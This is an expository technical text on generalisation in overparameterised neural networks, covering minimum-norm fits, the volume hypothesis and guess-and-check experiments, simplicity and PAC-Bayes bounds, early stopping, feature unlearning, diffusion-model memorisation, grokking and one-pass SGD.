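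The fit that gradient descent selects can be bad even when the labels have no noise. Xie and colleagues studied functions built from waves $e^{ikx}$ with frequencies $k$ from 0 to $D-1$, sampled at $n$ equally spaced points. Waves whose frequencies differ by a multiple of $n$ have the same values at those points.

Take $D=1024$ and $n=64$, and let the true function be the single wave with frequency 1. Sixteen frequencies (1, 65, 129 and so on up to 961) match all the samples equally well. The minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent from zero selects, gives each of them a coefficient of 1/16. Its squared error is

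$$\Big(\frac{15}{16}\Big)^2+15\Big(\frac1{16}\Big)^2=0.9375,$$

compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. The fit is right at the 64 sample points and close to zero across most of the space between them. For random targets of the same average size, Xie and colleagues proved that the expected error is exactly $1-n/D$ when $D$ is a multiple of $n$.

They also analysed a norm that penalises high frequencies more. Dividing each wave by $k+1$ before training makes gradient descent from zero minimise such a norm. The table compares both fits when the true wave has frequency 1 and when it has frequency 961.

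| True frequency | Plain minimum norm | Norm favouring low frequencies | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| 961 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 1 |

The 64 training labels are the same in both rows, so the data cannot be used to tell which norm is better. Preferring low frequencies gives almost perfect predictions if the true function is smooth, but does worse than predicting zero if it is not.

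Small differences between norms can matter just as much. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied noiseless regression with a sparse target and far more inputs than examples. They constructed a family of norms, controlled by a single setting, that combine the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value. The selected fit recovers the target when the setting is on one side of a critical value, but its error is as large as that of predicting zero when the setting is on the other side. In the limit of large samples, the training error is zero in both cases.

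## Whether the optimiser or the architecture does the selecting

Gradient descent is more likely to reach some exact fits than others, but this does not prove that this bias is why neural networks predict well. If nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data also predicted well, any method that found one of them would work.

This idea is called the volume hypothesis. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) define volume as probability under a fixed prior distribution over weights, such as the one that supplies starting weights for training. According to the hypothesis, among randomly drawn weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data are far more common than those that predict badly. If so, the architecture does most of the selecting, because it determines how much of the weight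 space each function occupies.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues argued for this view in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They trained networks with several methods that use no gradients and concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. On the rival view, fits that predict well may be rare, and gradient descent finds them because it is biased toward them.

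Comparing optimisers cannot easily show whether the optimiser or the architecture does the selecting. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that 11 gradient methods and two others all trained an image network to generalise far better than a linear model. But these methods may share a bias, since they all improve the network step by step.

### The guess-and-check test

A more direct test removes the optimiser altogether. Guess-and-check has three steps:

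1. Draw all the weights at random from the prior.
2. If the network misclassifies any training example, discard it and draw again.
3. Keep the first network that fits every example, and measure its test error.

Each network kept in this way is a random sample from all the networks that fit the training data, weighted by volume in parameter space. If these networks predict much worse than gradient-trained ones, gradient descent must be selecting fits that predict unusually well.

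The guess-and-check test takes a huge amount of computation. With two classes, random labels match all $n$ training labels with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks can do better or worse than this baseline, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with $n$, so experimenters have used the test only on a few dozen examples.

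### Why a random fit might predict well

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a counting argument for the volume hypothesis. Suppose a function called the teacher generates the labels, and a random draw of the weights reproduces the teacher exactly with probability $q$. The teacher fits every training set, so guess-and-check needs at most about $1/q$ draws on average. Since the draws do not depend on the training data, the method in effect picks from a list of about $1/q$ predictors fixed in advance.

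A predictor whose test error rate exceeds $\epsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that any such predictor on the list fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/q$, which becomes small once $n$ exceeds $\log(1/q)/\epsilon$. The exact theorem guarantees an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

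$$n>\frac{\log(1/q)+3\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

For example, if $q=10^{-30}$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, about 1,600 examples are enough. Lowering $q$ to $10^{-60}$ less than doubles the requirement, to about 3,000. No computer could make $10^{30}$ draws, but the theorem describes typical fits whether or not anyone can find one.

The guarantee is useful only if $q$ is not too small. If random weights produced every possible function equally often, $q$ would be far too small. Buzaglo and colleagues use random strings of bits as programs to show how redundancy prevents this. Suppose a computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that takes 20 bits, including the marker, then has a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, however long the strings are, because the remaining bits can take any values. Short programs are therefore much more likely than long ones, even though all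 strings are equally likely. This advantage would disappear if each program corresponded to exactly one string.

Wide networks have a similar redundancy. Consider a teacher with $m$ inputs and $d^*$ hidden units, and a wider network, the student, with $d$ hidden units. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero. The student reproduces the teacher if $d^*$ of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all the others have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those other units then make no difference. This fixes only $md^*+d$ weights, so

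$$q\ge Q^{-(md^*+d)}.$$

With 20 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and four possible values per weight, only 1,100 of the student's 21,000 weights need particular values. For $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires about 30,700 examples. A standard bound that counts every setting of the student's weights requires about 582,000.

Wider networks need more examples, because each extra hidden unit needs an output weight of zero. A network with 10,000 hidden units needs about 280,000 examples. Extra width adds more to this number in deeper networks, unless each unit has its own scaling factor that can switch it off.

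The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher produces the labels without noise, and nobody knows whether one exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the 25% test error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters existed. They could not check whether it does. They also extend the theorem to teachers that make some errors, but the requirement then grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

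### Random fits to 16 handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues compared guess-and-check with SGD on small two-class image tasks. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network lowers its training loss without changing its classifications, so they divided the outputs by a measure of weight size. Among networks with similar loss after this correction, guess-and-check and SGD gave similar test accuracy.

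Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guess-and-check and 83.6% for SGD. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because the scale of a layer does not affect the classifications.

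Large starting weights hindered SGD because they produce large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is almost zero and the gradients nearly vanish. Training then stalls with the decision boundary still close to the examples.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These already fitted all the training examples, but further training raised the test accuracy of nearly all of them to about the level SGD reached from ordinary starting weights. So with 16 examples, most exact fits, measured by volume, predict worse than the networks SGD finds.

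The two groups also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that, among random fits with the same corrected loss, wider networks predict better. Peleg and Hein replaced the correction with one based on how sharply the output changes with the input, and the trend reversed, so they relied on average test accuracy, which needs no correction. They tested three architectures on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 32 training examples. Widening the networks improved test accuracy with SGD but left it mostly unchanged with guess-and-check. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and SGD either worse or no better.

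These experiments are good evidence that gradient descent does some of the selecting when data are very scarce. They provide little evidence about larger training sets, where each additional example rules out more of the bad fits.

### Estimating volume with more data

Physicists face a similar counting problem when they estimate how many arrangements of a material's particles have a given energy. Their methods can estimate the volume of exact fits without waiting for a random guess to fit the data. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. The typical exact fit had very high test accuracy, which increased with the network's depth.

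Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks. They estimated the volume of weight settings at each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, networks with typical weight settings generally predicted better than those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

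Typical networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that test accuracy does not show. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), typical networks and networks trained with AdamW both learned modular arithmetic and then memorised some noisy examples. The typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the results of Peleg and Hein and of Yang and colleagues conflict because their training sets differed so much in size. They tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Random guessing would match all 600 labels about once in $10^{600}$ attempts, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics.

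Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate $g(A,Q)$ of how many settings have training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It accepts a move to $(A',Q')$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

so it favours combinations that seem rare. After each step it raises the estimate for its current combination, which discourages it from returning. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, it makes smaller adjustments and continues. The largest run took 645 hours.

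The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for the most common kind of exact fit and then for full-batch gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing. The base network has 75,958 weights, the deeper one 76,282 and the wider one 151,862.

| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
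| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Gradient descent beat random fits in every comparison, but its lead shrank from 21–30 percentage points with 30 examples to 5–14 points with 600. One exception was the deeper network on MNIST, where the lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Training with minibatches gave similar results and rarely beat full-batch training, so minibatch noise does not explain the advantage over random fits.

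Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The figures only partly support this, because a lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base network's typical fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew with more data. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which is consistent with their conclusion.

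Results from these networks are hard to extrapolate to large ones. Even the biggest training set had only 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and a typical network that fit it still predicted worse than one trained by gradient descent. With more data, the gap might close or level off. Binary weights also give a different prior from the continuous weights of ordinary networks. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate a geometric effect, not to model large-scale training.

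### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues studied how to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, a problem simple enough for proofs. In a matrix of rank one, all rows are multiples of a single row. If the top row is (1, 2) and the second row starts with 3, the second row's other entry must be 6. The model represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, which is equivalent to a network with linear units.

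With linear or tanh units, guess-and-check fails as the width grows. A product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so knowing that three entries are 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth, which is as likely to be near −6 as near 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check eventually does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data on whatever the measurements leave undetermined. Earlier work had proved that, given suitable measurements, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case. Alexander and colleagues describe that case as the first in which guess-and-check has been proven worse than gradient descent.

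Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. The probability that a random fit generalises badly falls in inverse proportion to the depth if the true matrix has rank one, the units are linear and the product is rescaled to a fixed size. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements matched both results.

The failure at large width is consistent with the narrow-teacher theorem, which requires more examples as the student widens. For a fixed training set, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies once the student is wide enough. The width result also assumes a fixed tolerance for training error, so guess-and-check might still avoid this failure if the tolerance were made stricter at each width.

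The success at large depth depends on the target having exactly the structure that deep products favour. This may help explain why experiments disagree about depth. Increasing depth helped on Zhang's spirals, hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and had mixed effects in those of Pakman and colleagues.

### Is simplicity the explanation?

Both sides of this debate often appeal to simplicity. Gradient descent may tend to find fits with small norms or smooth shapes, and random weights may produce simple functions more often than complex ones. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of this simplicity bias. They point out that whether a fit generalises well depends on the true pattern as well as the training set, so large volume alone cannot explain good predictions.

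Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity does not explain them either. Uniform convergence guarantees depend on the capacity of a whole class, so a small class of very complicated functions gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. They know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of one fitted model to good prediction. A function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. In the earlier example with waves, the low-frequency fit looks simpler, but in a language with a short name for frequency 961, the wave with that frequency would be the simple one.

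The strongest candidates for such a theorem are PAC-Bayes bounds, which score a predictor by the probability that a prior, fixed before seeing the data, assigns to it. In a simple version, one chooses a code in advance and describes the trained predictor in $b$ bits. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, its test error is at most 26% (with $\delta=0.05$). A network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten classes typically needs at least 166,000 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100%. This bound can therefore distinguish a network that learned a pattern from one that memorised, which the capacity bounds that failed in the random-label experiment could not do.

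The bound holds for any distribution and any code, so it can be checked for a particular trained network without assuming that the world is simple. Predicting in advance that the bound will be small requires assuming that the data have a fit that is short in the chosen code. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that defenders justify this assumption by pointing to the structure in real datasets. The bound also works partly by counting, since few predictors have short descriptions, so it is closer to the classical approach than it looks.

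It also cannot explain benign overfitting when labels are noisy, because memorising noise takes bits. In Nikolaou's experiment, every interpolating classifier stored about 2,400 bits of noise. Those bits alone would put the bound at about 45%, although the best method predicted almost as well as possible.

In a broader reply, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues that a model can generalise well without restrictions on what it can express. A very flexible model can fit noise and still generalise on structured data if it is biased towards simpler solutions among those that fit. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, which partly answers the objection about language, but the constant can be large compared with the data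 available. He must also assume that the patterns in real data have short programs.

The narrow-teacher theorem assumes that a small network produces the labels. If so, most random fits predict well given enough examples, which links simplicity to prediction. But this link depends on the teacher being simple, and the theorem covers random fits, not those that gradient descent finds.

Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because no method can predict new labels well if the labels are random. The objection therefore shows that explanations based on simplicity are incomplete without evidence about the data, but it does not refute them.

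Such evidence may have to come from one field at a time. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by Batterman and Woodward, who attribute networks' success on images to specific statistical regularities in natural images. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuited to some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data.

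## When during training a neural network overfits

Explanations based on implicit bias and volume concern the predictor at the end of training. But gradient descent produces a different predictor at every step, and the stopping point determines which one is used. If a run learns the pattern before it fits the noise, stopping in between gives a good predictor, even when the model could go on to fit every label exactly.

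### A strong direction and a weak one

Suppose the true function is $y=x_1$ and there are two training examples. The input (1, 0) has label 1, and the input (0, 0.1) has label 0.5, all of it noise. For a linear model that starts at zero, gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors follows

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=1-w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=0.01\,(5-w_2),$$

so $w_1=1-e^{-t}$ and $w_2=5(1-e^{-0.01t})$. If new inputs have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, the excess risk is $(w_1-1)^2+0.01\,w_2^2$.

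| Time | Weights | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.625 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.05) | 0.190 | 0.135 |
| 5 | (0.99, 0.24) | 0.113 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | (1.00, 3.16) | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 5.00) | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The second input is small, so it contributes little to the gradient, and the model takes 100 times as long to fit its label. Excess risk is lowest near $t=4.5$ and then rises about 400-fold. Stopping early would not prevent the model from fitting noise in the first label, because it fits that noise as fast as it fits the signal.

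Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. In a direction with curvature $v$, gradient flow reaches a fraction $1-e^{-vt}$ of the exact fit by time $t$, while ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ reaches $v/(v+\lambda)$. At $t=5$ and $\lambda=1/t=0.2$, gradient flow reaches 0.99 and ridge 0.83 in a direction with $v=1$, and both reach about 0.05 in a direction with $v=0.01$. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that with $\lambda=1/t$ the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs and stopping time.

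### When stopping early beats the final fit

Stopping early helps when the labels are noisy, the signal lies mainly in directions that the model fits early, and the noise would make the exact fit predict less accurately. If the label 0.5 in the example were signal, stopping at $t=5$ would leave an excess risk of 0.23, while the exact fit would have none.

Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, made these conditions precise for linear regression. They assume that the true weight vector has bounded length and that the inputs have independent components with light tails. When the variances of those components fall as $k^{-a}$ with $a>1$, the excess risk goes to zero as $n$ grows if training stops after many more than $1/\eta$ steps but far fewer than $n/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The excess risk of the final interpolating predictor does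 not go to zero on the same data, because overfitting is tempered in this power-law case. When overfitting is benign, there is no upper limit on the number of steps, so stopping early is unnecessary.

The width of the window matters because held-out data give only a noisy estimate of the best stopping time. Stopping near that time can greatly reduce test error. Xu, Yuan and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with 20% label noise. Its test error fell to 2.88% during training but had risen to 19.9% by the end.

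### Lazy training and feature learning

In a linear model, the data fix the strong and weak directions before training starts. A neural network can change its features as it learns, but it does not always do so. In lazy training, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

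The gradients at $\theta_0$ then act as fixed features, and training amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which is an inner product of these gradients. In feature learning, the gradients change substantially during training, so the features adapt to the task.

The scale of the initialisation largely determines whether a network trains lazily, with its features almost fixed, or learns new features, as it does in diagonal linear networks. Take a two-layer network whose weights have typical size $c$ and whose output starts near zero because its units cancel out. The output changes at a rate of about $c$ per unit of weight movement, so changing it by 1 means moving the weights by about $1/c$. With $c=10$, that is 1% of their size, which hardly alters the features. With $c=0.1$, the weights have to grow about tenfold. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training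 in Differentiable Programming*, showed that essentially any model can train lazily if its output is scaled up and starts close to zero.

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that an extremely wide network does not have to train lazily. Whether it does depends on how the output scales with the width $m$. In *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025), dividing the sum over units by $\sqrt m$ leads to the kernel regime, while dividing it by $m$ leads to the "mean field" regime, in which features change.

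### Three phases in a two-layer network

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed lazy training, feature learning and overfitting within a single model. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where each $w_i$ has length 1 and all the $a_i$ start at the same value. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions. The labels follow a single-index model, $y=\varphi(u^\top x)+\varepsilon$, so they depend on one unknown direction $u$ plus noise. The network trains by gradient flow on a fixed set of $n$ examples. Montanari and Urbani let $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow while keeping $n/(md)$, the number of examples per first-layer weight, constant. In their main figures it is 0.3, so the network is overparameterised.

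A Gaussian approximation makes the problem solvable. It replaces the error on each training example, which is a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. As $n$ and $d$ grow, training then follows a fixed set of equations for a few quantities, including the size $a$ of the second-layer weights and the overlap $q$ between each $w_i$ and the true direction $u$.

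If $a$ starts at order 1, which is the feature-learning scale, training has three phases:

| Time | Second-layer weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Growing, but far below $\sqrt m$ | Falls slowly | Roughly flat |
| Order $m$ and later | Order $\sqrt m$ | Falls to zero | Rises |

In the first phase, the units turn toward $u$. If the activation $\sigma$ matches the target function $\varphi$, $a$ and $q$ typically approach 1 and test error approaches the noise level. In the last phase, the network fits the noise and the overlap shrinks to order $1/\sqrt m$. Montanari and Urbani call this shrinkage feature unlearning. Test error ends at the level of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

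The product $aq$ stays near 1 throughout the last phase. A unit with a small overlap responds almost linearly to $u^\top x$, so the network keeps the linear part of the target and loses the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the noise variance is 0.09 and the nonlinear part of the target has variance 0.17. The expected squared error falls to about 0.09 by the end of the first phase. The paper's formulas give a final value between 0.26 and 0.30, because the lost nonlinear part adds to the noise.

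### Why fitting the noise takes so long

Overfitting is delayed because the second-layer weights must first become large, and they grow slowly. Bartlett proved in 1996 that the ability of such a network to fit random Gaussian labels is at most a constant times $\bar a\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\bar a$ is the average absolute second-layer weight. When $n$ is proportional to $md$, this bound is proportional to $\bar a/\sqrt m$, so the network cannot fit noise until $\bar a$ reaches order $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 units, $\bar a$ has to grow from about 1 to the order of 100.

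Montanari and Urbani also trained the network on labels that were pure noise. Training error stayed almost flat until a time that increased with $m$, then fell quickly to zero. Throughout this fall, the training error was close to the value the network would reach if $a$ were frozen at its current size.

If the second-layer weights start at order $\sqrt m$, training is lazy at first. The network learns roughly the best linear approximation to the target within a time of order $1/m$. The first-layer weights then move at right angles to $u$, which fits noise without improving predictions. If the starting weights are large enough, the network fits every label in a time of order 1 and does little or no feature learning.

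Only part of this account has been proved without the Gaussian approximation. Because the second-layer weights grow at most linearly in time, Montanari and Urbani bounded the gap between test and training error by a constant times $(a_0+a_1t)^2/\sqrt m$, with $a_0$ and $a_1$ independent of $m$. The gap is therefore small as long as $t$ is much less than $m^{1/4}$. For $m = 10{,}000$ units, $m^{1/4}$ is only 10, whereas the approximation predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000. They also proved that the equations for the first phase hold up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. The claims that overfitting occurs at times of order $m$ and that the network loses the learned direction rest on the approximation and on numerical solutions. Simulations of real two-layer networks trained with SGD support both claims.

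### Do larger networks overfit later?

In this model, larger networks overfit later, and the best time to stop training is the end of the first phase. But $n/(md)$ is constant, so doubling the number of units $m$ also doubles the number of examples $n$ for the same input dimension $d$. The result therefore does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on a fixed dataset. When Montanari and Urbani held $n/d$ constant instead, even very wide networks with every second-layer weight fixed at 1 could fit pure noise, as long as there were fewer than about 1.18 examples per input dimension in the case they computed.

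A network can also lose features it has learned without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied a similar network trained by one-pass SGD, where every batch is new. In some cases the weights' overlap with the true direction rose quickly and then drifted back toward zero. In their wide-network equations, the weights follow gradient descent on the test error, so test error does not rise as the overlap shrinks.

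Expanding those equations for small overlaps suggests why this happens. If the quadratic parts of the target and the activation have opposite signs, each unit adds curvature of the wrong sign. The network reduces this curvature by making $q$ smaller and $a$ larger, which preserves the linear part. Imai and colleagues found that a strong nonlinear term in the target promotes unlearning and that larger initial second-layer weights lessen it. A shrinking overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is overfitting.

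### Memorisation in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a test on more realistic networks. They learn by predicting the noise added to training images. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce those images instead of generating new ones, so overfitting appears as memorisation.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Networks with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. With $n$ training images, memorisation began after about $300n$ steps, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000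 images and 3 million for 10,000. More data therefore lengthened the period of training in which the model produced good new images.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorisation time grew in proportion to the number of training images, $n$, even with full-batch training, which uses every image at every step. This rules out the explanation that larger datasets delay memorisation simply because the model sees each image less often.

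They explain the delay with a solvable model whose first layer is random and fixed. As in the two-direction example, each direction has its own learning speed. In the overparameterised case, the speeds form two well-separated groups. The fast directions capture the overall distribution and do not slow down as $n$ grows. The slow directions capture details of individual training examples and take time proportional to $n$ to learn. If $n$ is large enough relative to the number of parameters, the model cannot memorise the data however long it trains.

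Bonnaire and colleagues also varied width on a fixed dataset, which the calculation with constant $n/(md)$ does not cover. Doubling the width halved both the time the network took to produce good images and the time it took to start memorising. The ratio of the two times depended only on the number of images. This is compatible with the two-layer theory, where the ratio is of order $m$ and $m$ grows in proportion to $n$ for a given input dimension. The evidence covers only networks of 1 to 16 million parameters, mostly trained with SGD, whereas most diffusion models are trained with Adam. On synthetic data, both times also appeared with Adam, after far fewer steps.

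### Grokking: an exact fit first, good predictions later

Sometimes a network overfits first and generalises later. In 2022, Power and colleagues described this pattern, which they called grokking, in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer soon fitted the training examples but predicted new ones badly, and its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100% only much later.

Linear regression with weight decay can produce the same delay. The earlier training example has input (1, 2) and label 5. If the true weights are (1, 2), gradient flow from (3, 0) quickly reaches the exact fit (3.4, 0.8), leaving an error of (2.4, −1.2) in the weights. This error doesn't change the prediction on the training example, so only weight decay reduces it, by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$ for strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.001$ and standard normal test inputs, the squared training error falls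 to 0.01 at about $t=0.6$, but the excess risk doesn't fall to 0.01 until about $t=3{,}300$. Reducing $\lambda$ tenfold makes the excess risk take ten times as long to reach that level.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that test error can fall long after training error in overparameterised ridge regression with noiseless labels. The delay grows as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and logarithmically with the size of the random starting weights. In the paper's standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the bounds imply that training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while test error takes at least about 12,000. The training data are enough to determine a good predictor from the start, but the random starting weights keep test error high at first. The case of noisy labels is still open, though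 the method of proof suggests that very small weight decay might then prevent good generalisation altogether.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved a similar two-stage result for nonlinear models, under smoothness conditions, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025). As $\lambda$ approaches zero, training first converges as it would without weight decay. Over times of order $1/\lambda$, the weights then drift among solutions with the same training error, in the direction that shrinks them fastest. In *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), a three-weight model trained on one example behaves this way from every starting point. The theorem describes only the weights, and the smaller solution may not predict better. If the true weights in the regression example were (3.4, 0.8), the same drift would make predictions worse.

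Boursier and colleagues know of no regression example of grokking without weight decay. In classification, grokking can occur without weight decay because the margin can keep widening long after the network fits the training data perfectly. Several researchers explain grokking as a late shift from lazy training to feature learning. Montanari and Urbani's two-layer network does the opposite, learning features first and later behaving like a kernel method.

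In both orders, the size of the weights changes slowly after an initial fast phase, but in opposite directions. The two-layer network starts with small weights and becomes able to fit noise as they grow. The grokking model starts with large weights and, as they shrink, loses a random component that the data never constrained. Label noise and the scale of the starting weights therefore strongly affect which order occurs.

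Kur and colleagues offer a different account, based on minimum-norm fits, that does not depend on the starting weights. They studied regression with Gaussian inputs and a penalty on some norm of the coefficients. As one weakens the penalty until the fit becomes exact, the last bit of fitting can either help or hurt predictions:

| Penalty and data | Effect of the last bit of fitting |
|---|---|
| Euclidean norm, noisy labels | Hurts |
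| Euclidean norm, noiseless labels | Almost none |
| Sum of absolute values, noisy labels | Hurts |
| Sum of absolute values, noiseless labels, sparse target, just enough examples to recover it | Helps greatly |
| $\ell_q$ norm with $q$ between 1 and 2, very sparse target, far more features than examples | Helps, even with noisy labels |

In the last case, the benefit grows as the target becomes sparser and as $q$ gets closer to 1. If the true coefficients are Gaussian, and therefore not sparse, the last bit of fitting hurts for every $1 \le q < 2$. Whether an exact fit is worth reaching therefore depends on both the label noise and how well the norm matches the target.

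Experiments gave the same ordering. In diagonal linear networks, the late gain was larger with a smaller initialisation and a sparser target. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, it was larger with a smaller output scale. This theory describes how much predictions improve near an exact fit, but not how long that takes, so it complements the weight-decay account.

It is unclear how often grokking occurs in ordinary training. Boursier and colleagues cite work that produced it in image classification and sentiment analysis, but only by combining small datasets, large starting weights and weight decay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that it may appear only in very specific situations.

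## Why one pass over fresh samples does not overfit

Each step of one-pass SGD follows, on average, the slope of the test error. For convex problems, this leads to a bound on test error that does not include the number of parameters. The bound doesn't cover training error, which can stay high even when the predictor is nearly optimal.

### Fresh and reused gradients

Write $R(\theta)$ for the test error of a model with parameters $\theta$. In one-pass SGD, $\theta_t$ depends only on examples 1 to $t-1$, so example $t$ is independent of it. Hold $\theta_t$ fixed and average over all the values that example $t$ could take. If gradients are bounded, the average of the gradient is the gradient of the average, so

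$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big]=\nabla R(\theta_t).$$

The gradient on an unused example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test error.

For example, let each data point $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model be a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The gradient on one example is $\theta-z$, and the gradient of the test error is $\theta$, so the best value is $\theta=0$. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, the first example is +1, and the step size is 0.1, so the first step moves $\theta$ to 0.1. A fresh example now gives a gradient of −0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average is 0.1, which is the gradient of the test error, so a fresh example moves $\theta$ back toward 0 on average. Reusing the first example gives a gradient of −0.9 and moves $\theta$ further from 0. For a given $\theta$, the gradient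 on a reused example does not average to the gradient of the test error, because $\theta$ already depends on that example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues use this kind of dependence to construct convex problems on which later epochs overfit.

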